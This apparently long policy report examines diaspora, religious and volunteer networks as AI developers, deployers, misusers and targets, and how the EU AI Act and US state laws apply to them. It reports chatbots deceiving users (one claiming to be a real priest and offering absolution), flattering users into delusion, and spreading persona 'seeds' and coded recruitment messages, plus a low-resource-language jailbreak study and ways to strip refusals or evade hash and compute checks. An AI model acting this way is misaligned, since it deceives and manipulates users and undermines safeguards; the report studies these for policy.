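The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought for an independent Tamil state in Sri Lanka until the army defeated them in 2009. Nearly a quarter of the country's Tamils left during the war, and Human Rights Watch (2006) put the resulting diaspora at 600,000 to 800,000 people. According to GSDRC's *Diaspora involvement in insurgencies*, the Tigers had a network in more than 40 countries, and Tamils abroad were the main economic support for their campaign.

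*Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001), a RAND study of who backed guerrilla movements after the Cold War, devotes much of a chapter to the Tamil Tigers' publicity and fundraising among Tamils abroad. OODA Loop, a security news site, points out that besides providing money, lawful donations help an armed group hide income from crime and claim that its people support it.

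In the 2000s the Tigers also needed buyers abroad who could pass as ordinary customers. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2008) describes a worldwide smuggling operation that served other armed groups too, but StrategyPage is a military news site and not a strong source. American court records are better evidence. A Canadian engineering graduate pleaded guilty in New York to supporting the Tigers, after prosecutors accused him of helping them obtain aviation equipment and software for designing submarines. The software is the closest parallel to AI, though a group that wants an open-weight model today can download it without such a buyer.

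Many Tamils gave willingly, but others gave out of fear. In its report on the fundraising drive of late 2005 and early 2006, Human Rights Watch described collectors who told people they could not go back to Sri Lanka to see their families unless they paid. A woman in Toronto with a brother in Sri Lanka said, "I'm going to do whatever they ask." The same pressure silenced people who wanted to criticise the Tigers' human rights abuses.

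Some Tamils objected strongly to the report. Sangam's *HRW Backtracks* (2006), on a Tamil advocacy site, quoted a follow-up statement in which Human Rights Watch said the accusations of extortion concerned only a small number of individuals. Human Rights Watch also explained that it had relied on in-depth interviews rather than a sample of the population. Its report is therefore good evidence that coercion happened in several countries, but it can't show what share of donors gave out of fear.

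A good threat model would have named the Tamil Tigers as the actor, their collectors as agents, and the Tamil diaspora as both a source of money and a group the Tigers harmed. Listing the diaspora only as a source of funds would have treated victims of extortion as accomplices, even though victims and willing donors sometimes lived in the same household. Diaspora funding channels also had peaceful uses. GSDRC notes that Sikh institutions abroad, which helped sustain the separatist insurgency in Punjab, also raised money for humanitarian and social causes there.

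### Language communities as developers

Communities that share a language are the clearest examples of such groups developing AI. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, began at a machine learning conference in 2019, according to *Masakhane* (2020). Its members listed ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", as the paper's first author to represent the whole community.

They had good reason to organise. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) reports that Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, yet only five of the 2,695 institutional affiliations at the main language-technology conferences of 2018 were African. Commercial developers usually pay large numbers of online workers to label text, but for most African languages there were too few such workers to hire.

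Masakhane brought in people who spoke the languages and taught them to train and evaluate translation models. Members coordinated on Slack and GitHub, and experienced ones mentored newcomers. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) describes two problems this fixed. Some of the paired sentences in the datasets were poor translations of each other because the people who wrote the texts had no contact with the people who assembled the datasets. The scores also measured the wrong things, since the people scoring the models had no contact with their intended users.

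The network grew from 144 participants in 2020 (*Lanfrica*, 2020) to over 1,000 members by 2022 (*Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages*, 2022). By then its members had produced 46 translation benchmarks, most of them from English into 39 African languages. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that speakers of these languages may not be the main beneficiaries, because companies with more data and computing power can use the results in their own products and give nothing back.

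Masakhane is better evidence about language communities than about diasporas, because its 2020 participants came from 17 African countries and only two others, the United States and Germany. A clearer diaspora case is Monlam AI, which Tibetan exiles in India launched in 2023 under the Buddhist monk Geshe Lobsang Monlam. Its tools translate, transcribe and read Tibetan aloud. There is very little research on how many other emigrant associations build AI, or how well they do it.

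Religious groups have contributed to this work mostly by translating their own scriptures and magazines. Masakhane's early models learned largely from JW300, a dataset that academics compiled from Jehovah's Witnesses publications in more than 300 languages. The dataset later became unavailable because it violated the Witnesses' terms of use. In 2023 Meta trained speech recognition for more than 1,100 languages, mainly on recordings of people reading the New Testament. Missionaries translated these texts for religious reasons, but few other organisations had reason to produce so much text and speech in languages with little commercial value.

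### Religious chatbots

Most religious chatbots run on models that a company trained. In 2023, for example, a student in Kolkata built QuranGPT on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and an engineer in Bangalore built a chatbot on GPT-3 that answers from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. Longbeard, a technology company run by Catholics, launched Magisterium AI the same year. The chatbot searches a library of Church documents and has a model write an answer from the relevant passages, with references.

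This method, called retrieval, lets clergy review part of the system. Scholars can approve a library once, but not check every answer. If a chatbot gets 20,000 questions a day and a scholar needs two minutes to check each reply, that is about 670 hours of work each day, or more than 80 people working full time. The library also doesn't determine how the model interprets a passage.

Some early failures of religious chatbots were embarrassing, and others were potentially dangerous. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot in the form of an animated priest called Father Justin. It told users it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution. Within days the organisation removed its clerical collar and title. In 2023 the news site Rest of World found that several chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita condoned killing when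 it was a person's duty. No temple had authorised these chatbots, but a user who thinks a god is answering may not check whether one has.

Demand for spiritual advice from chatbots seems to be rising. Shipley's *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026) cites Pew research finding that about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. These figures cover emotional support rather than religion, but the two can be hard to separate when someone asks why a relative died. AsiaOne's *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) begins with a family in this situation in Chennai, India, and reports that gurus are now joining the chatbot trend.

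Chatbots tend to agree with people, which is less appropriate in a confessor than in a commercial app. *Millions turn to AI chatbots for spiritual guidance and confession*, which summarises a newspaper report, quotes the chief technology officer of Pray.com describing them as "yes men". He thought a little affirmation did people good, but Heidi Campbell, who studies religion and technology, objected that chatbots tell users what they want to hear. Father Mike Schmitz, a popular Catholic podcaster, worried more about who else might read the conversations. A priest is forbidden to reveal a confession, whereas a company might keep a copy and have to hand it to a court.

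Impostors can exploit religious trust with AI-generated videos. In late 2025, Schmitz warned followers about videos that imitated his face and voice. Investigators call this kind of fraud affinity fraud because it relies on the trust that members of a group already have in one another. People may be less suspicious of a request for money when it comes in a video of their own pastor than when it comes in an email from a stranger.

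### Religious bodies as voices in governance

Religious leaders have been heard on AI policy more than most other groups outside government and industry. In February 2020, the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. It has six principles, including transparency and impartiality. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions followed in Hiroshima in 2024. The signatories created no means of enforcing the Call.

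The Vatican's own statements have since become more detailed. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* says that *Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warned against lethal autonomous weapons and asked that several levels of society share decisions about regulating AI. Pope Leo XIV then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has much greater authority in Catholic teaching than *Antiqua et Nova*. He presented it in person on May 25, 2026, with the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah among the guests, according to Wikipedia's article *Magnifica Humanitas*. In July the Holy See was still urging governments to cooperate on AI, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*.

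It is hard to tell whether any of this has changed a company's decisions, since Microsoft and IBM might have adopted similar principles anyway. But the Church has schools, hospitals and about 1.4 billion members, so its views could affect which AI systems many institutions buy. This influence would be more concrete than signing a declaration, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### States that use AI against exiles

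Exiles often face pressure from the government of the country they left. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,219 physical incidents by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, including assaults, abductions and unlawful deportations. The count excludes online threats and spying, where AI would help those governments most.

The best evidence on AI comes from OpenAI. In February 2025 it reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to search social media for calls to protest in Western countries about human rights in China. The users said the tool sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. A year later OpenAI described a Chinese law enforcement official who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against dissidents abroad. The campaign's operators had impersonated American immigration officials and forged a court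 document. ChatGPT contributed little to the campaign, and OpenAI learned of it only because the official used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

Language used to give small communities some protection, because governments had to find people who could read it. Suppose an exile community posts 50,000 messages a day and a reader needs 20 seconds for each. Reading a day's messages takes about 280 hours, which would require 35 full-time staff who know the language. At 100 tokens a message, a model has to process 5 million tokens, which would cost about $5 at $1 per million tokens. The model would make mistakes, but an official who only wants a list of people to look at more closely may not care.

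Better language technology can harm the people who build it. A translation model that lets a refugee read a hospital letter also lets a foreign ministry read the refugee's messages. This risk is a reason to ask speakers which data they want to publish, but not a good reason to stop building such models, because a government with enough money can commission its own.

Spies have also exploited the trust that exiles place in software in their own language. In 2024 the security company ESET found malware in installers of Tibetan translation software. In 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that attackers had sent leading members of the World Uyghur Congress a malicious copy of a Uyghur text editor. Neither attack depended on AI, but attackers could use a community AI tool as a lure just as effectively.

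### Spiritual communities around chatbots

Since 2025, some people have formed groups around the belief that a chatbot has awakened or is passing on a spiritual message. Their members usually meet online and live in many countries. Writing about these groups mixes well-documented facts with guesswork.

The most detailed account is by the software engineer Adele Lopez, who read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025, a trickle over the next few months, and a sudden increase at the start of April, mostly among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The pattern went roughly as follows:

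1. A user announced that a chatbot had "awakened".
2. The user's earlier interests faded from the account, and posts that the chatbot had largely written replaced them.
3. Many users then started a project, such as a manifesto, an online group or a campaign for AI rights.
4. Some shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots, or "spores", which are files that preserve one particular character.

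The chatbots' texts kept returning to spirals, recursion and consciousness, so Lopez called the ideas Spiralism. When she tried some of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, they worked about half the time. *Parasitic AI*, her later article for CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI risks, reports that about 30 percent of the users she followed began a project.

Lopez estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, though TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) notes that the number is uncertain. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, so 10,000 cases would be one in 50,000 users. The estimate may miss private cases and include people who were only playing along.

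According to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), many of the accounts attracted little or no response, and some believers seemed to be writing so that their posts would be included in the training data of future models. Activity fell after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, briefly in August 2025 and then permanently in February 2026. About half of the accounts Lopez recorded have since stopped posting on the subject.

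These believers sometimes organised. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes a Rolling Stone report that people were working together to spread the ideas through Reddit and Discord. Lopez also decoded messages that two chatbots had exchanged in a simple code, with their users copying them back and forth. The messages included a schedule of three social media posts a day, a list of roles for recruits and a doctrine that prohibited lethal force. Other users wrote plans to replace present civilisation, which Lopez considered silly and unrealistic.

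Explanations of why this happened are conjectural. Lopez compares the chatbot's character to a parasite that makes its user help it spread, though she points out that a real parasite need not intend anything. Others have extended the comparison, as in *Persona Parasitology*. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o flattered people and mirrored their interests, and users who liked the results posted them for others to copy. This fits Lopez's finding that many of the users were already interested in mysticism, though she had no comparison group. Neither account fully explains why the imagery was so consistent. Lopez produced similar behaviour in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, so models didn't need to learn it from the 2025 posts.

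Flattery can be surprisingly powerful even with a sensible user, as *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues. An ideal Bayesian is someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 percent chance of having made a great discovery, and believes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the discovery is real. Each agreement doubles the odds, so after ten the odds are

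(1 ÷ 99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3,

or a probability of about 91 percent. If the chatbot would have agreed anyway, the ten agreements were worth nothing.

The same paper cites almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented. These cases concern individuals, as do the chat logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). One user in those logs came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and that its employees had to be killed. The user died by suicide. The case is a serious warning about chatbots, but there is no sign that a community encouraged the belief.

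Counts of AI accounts are even less useful as a measure of believers. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 1.5 million accounts within four days of opening in January 2026, and some of the agents produced a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Hyde (2026) reports in *Prophet bots* that there were about 62,000 posts, so at least 95 percent of the accounts had posted nothing. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned all the agents. Owners can also give their agents personalities (Michigan Public, 2026), so an agent's professed faith may only reflect its owner's sense of humour.

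Earlier forecasts were partly right. The Conversation's *Gods in the machine* predicted sects based on AI, warned that designers might exploit followers or that chatbots might ask followers to do something dangerous, and argued against suppressing such religions. Aum Shinrikyo showed that a small sect can become very dangerous, but it had a leader who controlled its money and members. The Spiralists have no leader or common funds, and OpenAI could disrupt much of the movement by retiring one product.

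### What these networks supply

Diasporas and religious groups can provide trusted messengers, money, translators and public legitimacy across borders. They rarely provide computing power, although some could afford it. Suppose 200,000 emigrant households support a cause and one in five gives $300 a year:

40,000 × $300 = $12 million.

At $2 an hour, $12 million would rent 6 million hours on H100 chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, those hours would provide about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 18 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and more than Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. But a diaspora could download Kimi K2.5 for free, so it would do better to spend the money on adapting a model or on things that can't be downloaded.

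| Role | What the network adds | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Speakers, texts and volunteers | Good for language communities, thin for emigrant associations |
| Deployer | Trust and endorsement | Many religious chatbots, but little on their effects |
| Misuser | Money, buyers abroad and cover | No well-documented case involving a diaspora association or mainstream congregation |
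| Voice in governance | Legitimacy and a large audience | Many statements, little on whether they changed anything |
| Target | Trust that states and fraudsters can exploit | Several documented cases, mostly from companies and security researchers |

The Tamil Tigers are the best support for treating diaspora networks as underweighted threats, because supporters abroad kept a war going. But in the formula that multiplies attempts, success rate and severity, those supporters mainly raised the success rate of an armed group that already existed. A threat model can represent this by including the outside money and helpers that a violent group can draw on. Adding a diaspora to the list of attackers would make the model less accurate and invite the stigma that civil-liberties groups worry about.

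The case that threat models give diaspora and religious groups too little weight as victims is stronger, because these groups have already been harmed. But a forged court document aimed at one dissident falls far below the thresholds in company frameworks. Companies ban the accounts responsible, but nobody is required to test beforehand how well a new model reads Uyghur messages or imitates a particular preacher.

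These groups could also help test models. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated dangerous requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and other languages with little training data, and GPT-4 answered 79 percent of them, compared with under 1 percent in English. Models have improved a great deal since, but few companies employ enough speakers of small languages to know how much of that gap remains. Networks like Masakhane and many churches have enough speakers to find out.

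## Which rules reach developers and users that are not companies

No law requires an AI company to pay speakers of small languages to test its models. Laws that regulate AI developers seldom apply to the language projects, forums and churches that build on those models, even though some of the definitions are broad enough to include a single volunteer.

### Where legal duties begin

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider" of a model. Article 3 of the Act includes as providers any person, public authority, agency or "other body" that develops a model and places it on the European market under its own name, even for free. A student or a monastery could therefore be a provider. But supplying a model counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", and nobody has settled what that means for volunteers.

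Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) quotes EU guidance on other products, which generally excludes hobbyists and charities that supply something only occasionally. A non-profit that operates like a business can still be covered. Hugging Face hosts many volunteers' models and benefits from a narrow reading of the Act, but the guidance it quotes does support that reading.

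The table's European entries follow the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which the Commission's *General FAQ* and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explain. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The American entries come from the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and from two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

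| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data, and appoint a representative if based outside the EU |
| The same, if free and open source | The same | Only the copyright policy and the summary |
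| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | All of the above, even if open source, plus notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, large developers | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Also publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks |
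| New York's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds, with universities exempt | Similar to California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Modelled on the California and New York laws | Similar, plus yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

California's legislators deliberately left smaller projects out of SB 53. They wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The European Commission also designed its rule on modified models so that most people who adapt a model would not have a provider's duties.

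### A volunteer collective trains a large model

If volunteers pooled their chips to train a model as large as Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the model would pass the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 did not reach that threshold, though a smaller model can still count if it does a wide range of tasks well. The Commission would normally treat the project's coordinator, or the consortium itself, as the provider. If the coordinator is a start-up and contributors earn cryptocurrency, as in Covenant's case, officials could easily call the project commercial. Volunteers who publish a model for free may have no duties under the EU AI Act, which also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

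An open-source collective that counts as a provider has to summarise its training data. This takes little work for a group that already publishes its data, as LAION did.

The duties grow abruptly at 10²⁵ FLOP, which a network of Folding@home's size might in theory reach in 100 days. The group would then have to evaluate the model, track incidents and protect the weights, although protecting weights makes little sense after the group has published them. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A group with no income would therefore still face a maximum of €15 million, though the Commission could fine it far less.

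California's law would apply to the collective only if it used about 200 times as much computation as Covenant. The collective would then have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It would not have to assess whether the model helps people make weapons unless it had $500 million in revenue.

Regulators also need someone to contact, such as a foundation or start-up, but Kryś and colleagues see no obvious point of accountability in a fully decentralised network. The Commission could still reach European businesses that use the network's model. If the model's developers have explicitly excluded its use in the EU, a business that builds it into a product there becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

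### A forum publishes a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the original figure is unknown, the fallback is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. For an ordinary model of 30 billion parameters, the smaller fallback corresponds to

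(3.3 × 10²²) ÷ (6 × 3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or more than 180 billion. The diocese's fine-tuning used 10 million. Stripping out a model's refusals also takes little data, so a forum that does so and publishes the result has no duties under this rule.

California's law probably does not cover a hobbyist who alters a very large open model. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning together toward its computing threshold, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. New York's law is clearer. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

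Sites that host the model also avoid the AI Act's obligations for providers, because the European guidelines treat the uploader as the provider. The Act therefore applies to the forum's model mainly through the company that trained the original. If training the original took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, that company has to assess risks from the model's use. For an open-weight model, that should include its use after others remove the safeguards. Otherwise, enforcement depends on criminal laws about particular harms, such as Britain's ban on models for making child abuse images.

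### A church offers a chatbot to members abroad

A church in Texas might launch a chatbot under its own name, built on a company's model, for members in France. The AI Act has separate rules for finished systems like this one. Its definition of a provider includes a body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The definition of "putting into service" doesn't mention commercial activity, so the church's charitable purpose probably wouldn't exempt it. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that the Act also applies to foreign providers if people use the system's output in the EU, so the church's location wouldn't exempt it either.

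The church's main duty is to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. This duty took effect in August 2026, and Osborne points out that releasing the software as open source doesn't remove it. Father Justin, the chatbot that claimed to be a real priest, would have been a clear breach if the rule had applied in 2024 and Europeans had used it. The duty doesn't cover the quality of the advice, so a chatbot that identified itself as AI could condone killing without breaching it.

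A national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products follow EU rules, could order changes but would have trouble collecting a fine from a church with no property in Europe. The American state laws wouldn't apply to the church, because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

### A violent group uses a commercial service

A violent group that uses a chatbot for its work may be a "deployer" under the AI Act. Police would in practice pursue it under criminal law, so the duties that matter are those of the company that provides the chatbot.

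SB 53 asks large developers to manage catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A bombing planned with a chatbot's advice on conventional explosives would therefore fall outside the definition, even if it killed as many people as the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. Brobst's complaint that AI labs neglect conventional weapons also applies to this law.

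European law defines a serious incident more broadly, to include a single death. But an incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead to the death, directly or indirectly, and a company could argue that a chatbot that answered a question accurately had not malfunctioned. Until a regulator tests this argument, it is unclear whether a company would have to report a case like the Delhi bombing.

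Companies may be the only ones able to notice such cases in time. According to GNET, existing counter-terrorism monitoring missed the use of AI in nearly all of a growing cluster of violent extremist incidents in 2025 and 2026.

### Dedicated tests and shared intelligence

Heath recommends that experts inside and outside the labs regularly test new models for extremist use and publish some of the results. Heath also suggests that GIFCT, the technology companies' counter-terrorism forum, might run a system for collecting, checking and sharing intelligence about how terrorists misuse AI. Government AI institutes, including those in the EU, Britain, the United States and China, would set up permanent units for the subject.

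GIFCT's members already share hashes, digital fingerprints of known terrorist images and videos, but these can't detect images that a propagandist has newly generated. The intelligence system would fill this gap. Heath wants companies to share jailbreak methods and patterns of misuse as well. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a similar "fusion center" because companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the information.

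The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a proposed US law, would require intelligence officials to report to Congress every year for six years, but it would place no duties on developers.

Terrorists' use of AI may not matter enough to justify all this, but the tests, at least, take little work. If a specialist spent three minutes grading each answer to XGuard's 3,840 prompts, grading one model would take 192 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. A company could afford that for every major release even if the risk turned out to be modest.

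Intelligence sharing raises a more serious problem, since companies might pass on the names of innocent people who asked alarming questions. They could avoid much of this by sharing methods, and sharing names only in cases that justify calling the police. Neither measure would catch a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computer, although testing the model before release might reveal the danger.

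### Coordination between the United States and China

In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries adopt common safeguards for cyber, chemical and biological requests, so that people can't switch to the less restrictive country's models. He also wants the governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up a hotline in case a group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other.

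Part of this now exists. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". The incident channel is close to Chan's hotline, but these accounts don't cover what either government will do about small groups.

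Common safeguards would matter most for open-weight models, since most of the best ones are Chinese. Qi Haotian suggests starting with narrow steps that wouldn't require political agreement, such as similar limits on chemical and biological outputs. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor, doubts that two countries are enough, because AI spreads far more easily than nuclear technology and people can turn to whichever system has the weakest rules. He sees a bilateral agreement as the start of a wider one through the United Nations. The two countries could still achieve a good deal, because they produce nearly all the leading models.

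Exchanging information about individuals would be much riskier. China has long described some Uyghur exile leaders as terrorists, and one of its officials has already used ChatGPT in a campaign against dissidents abroad, so exiles could end up on a shared list of suspicious users. The two governments could instead exchange attack methods without naming anyone, which would help engineers on both sides nearly as much.

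### Testing before release and duties on hosting sites

It makes sense to test a model before its developers publish the weights, while they can still change it. The test has to cover the model without its refusals, because somebody will probably remove them. The main objection concerns open research. While legislators were drafting the AI Act, GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act "risks chilling open source AI development", and EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* argued that open, non-profit and academic work helps make AI safe and accountable.

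A flat requirement would burden small projects most. A hypothetical $50,000 evaluation would add about 3 percent to the estimated cost of Covenant-72B but cost nearly 17 times as much as Orion-100B's short training run. Regulators could reduce this burden by requiring expensive tests only for models near the frontier and giving everyone else free test suites. A project that lightly modifies a tested model could rely on the original results unless it had removed safeguards or trained the model on dangerous material.

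Hosting sites can act against a model after its release, and a duty to do so would cover the forum's modified model, which current rules for developers do not. The EU already requires platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from the authorities, and Britain's Online Safety Act also requires removal. Those rules apply to content, which probably doesn't include model weights.

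Nobody could check every model by hand. At ten minutes each, checking the 368,944 text models that CSIS counted on Hugging Face would take more than 61,000 hours. A realistic duty would require sites to respond to complaints, search descriptions for obviously abusive purposes and block repeat uploads. Exact copies are easy to block because they have the same hash, but an uploader can get around that check by changing a single weight.

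Sites might also remove legitimate research to avoid trouble. A right of appeal would limit this, as would restricting removal to a narrow list of models, such as those for making sexual images of real people. Like Civitai's ban, the duty would mostly stop casual abusers, who may account for a large share of the deepfakes.

### Chips and DNA orders

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. Cloud companies already keep billing records that reveal large training runs. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to hide it. Chips that count their own operations would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread.

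Checks on cloud customers also miss runs that people divide between suppliers. Each of Covenant's roughly 17 simultaneous participants used eight chips for 80 days:

8 × 24 × 80 = 15,360 chip-hours.

Together they used about 261,000 chip-hours. If each had rented from a different cloud company, no company that checked only customers renting more than 50,000 chip-hours would have noticed any of them. Suppliers could pool their records, but Kryś and colleagues note that machines training a model over the internet can communicate so rarely that the run is hard to recognise. INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised once every 38 minutes.

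Chip controls would do nothing about the diocese or a forum that strips a model's safeguards. They remain useful for restricting very large training runs and for limiting how many copies of a large model a group can run, which Kryś and colleagues think will continue to require specialised chips.

DNA screening works at a later step. Firms that make synthetic DNA compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. In the Brookings essays, Michael O'Hanlon lists screening people who want advanced synthesis tools among the promising ideas in a field where inspectors have few large buildings to watch. A buyer might split an order between firms or find one that doesn't screen, so the measure depends on nearly all suppliers taking part and sharing warnings. Screening can stop someone even if their AI model ran on a private machine and left no record, but it doesn't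 help against bombs, fraud or propaganda.

### Working with the communities

Companies and governments could also pay communities to test models, report scams and explain how people really use these tools. Suppose a company hired five speakers in each of 100 languages for 40 hours at $30 an hour:

5 × 100 × 40 × $30 = $600,000.

That is about 0.12 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which American state laws treat a developer as large. The testers could look for gaps like those the Brown University researchers found in GPT-4, including any that put exiles at risk. A church could report fake videos of its clergy. Partnerships can also help volunteers follow the law. Hugging Face, for example, has a free tool that helps developers work out whether the AI Act applies to them.

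People may reasonably suspect that a partnership is disguised surveillance. They may also object, as some of Masakhane's supporters have, to companies profiting from cheap community work. Fair pay would address part of that complaint. To address the remaining concerns, companies would have to let communities control their own data, collect information about the model's failures but not about members, and keep the work separate from policing.

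### Which responses depend on the kind of group

| Response | Which of the four cases it would affect | Does the kind of group matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism tests and shared intelligence | Violent group | Yes, because testers need to know how particular movements recruit and plan |
| Common safeguards in the United States and China | Violent group, and the modified model to some extent | No |
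| Exchange of names between governments | Violent group | Yes, and the governments disagree about who is violent |
| Testing before release | Collective, and the modified model through its original | Hardly |
| Chip and cloud controls | Collective, if its training run is very large | No |
| DNA screening | Violent group, if it needs synthetic DNA | No |
| Duties on hosting sites | Modified model | No, but the model's purpose does |
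| Partnership with communities | Church, and language projects like the collective | Yes |

Giving these groups more weight in threat models would therefore change little about chip controls or DNA screening. It would justify spending more on extremism tests and community testers, and it would give regulators a reason to consider what a modification does as well as how much computation it took.

Simply lowering the compute thresholds would not be justified, because a threshold low enough to cover the forum's modified model would also cover the diocese and nearly every language project. It still would not affect the violent group, which trains nothing. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider the views of the open-source community. If the department wants to reach harmful modified models, it would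 do better to recommend a separate, narrow rule about removing a model's safeguards and publishing the result.
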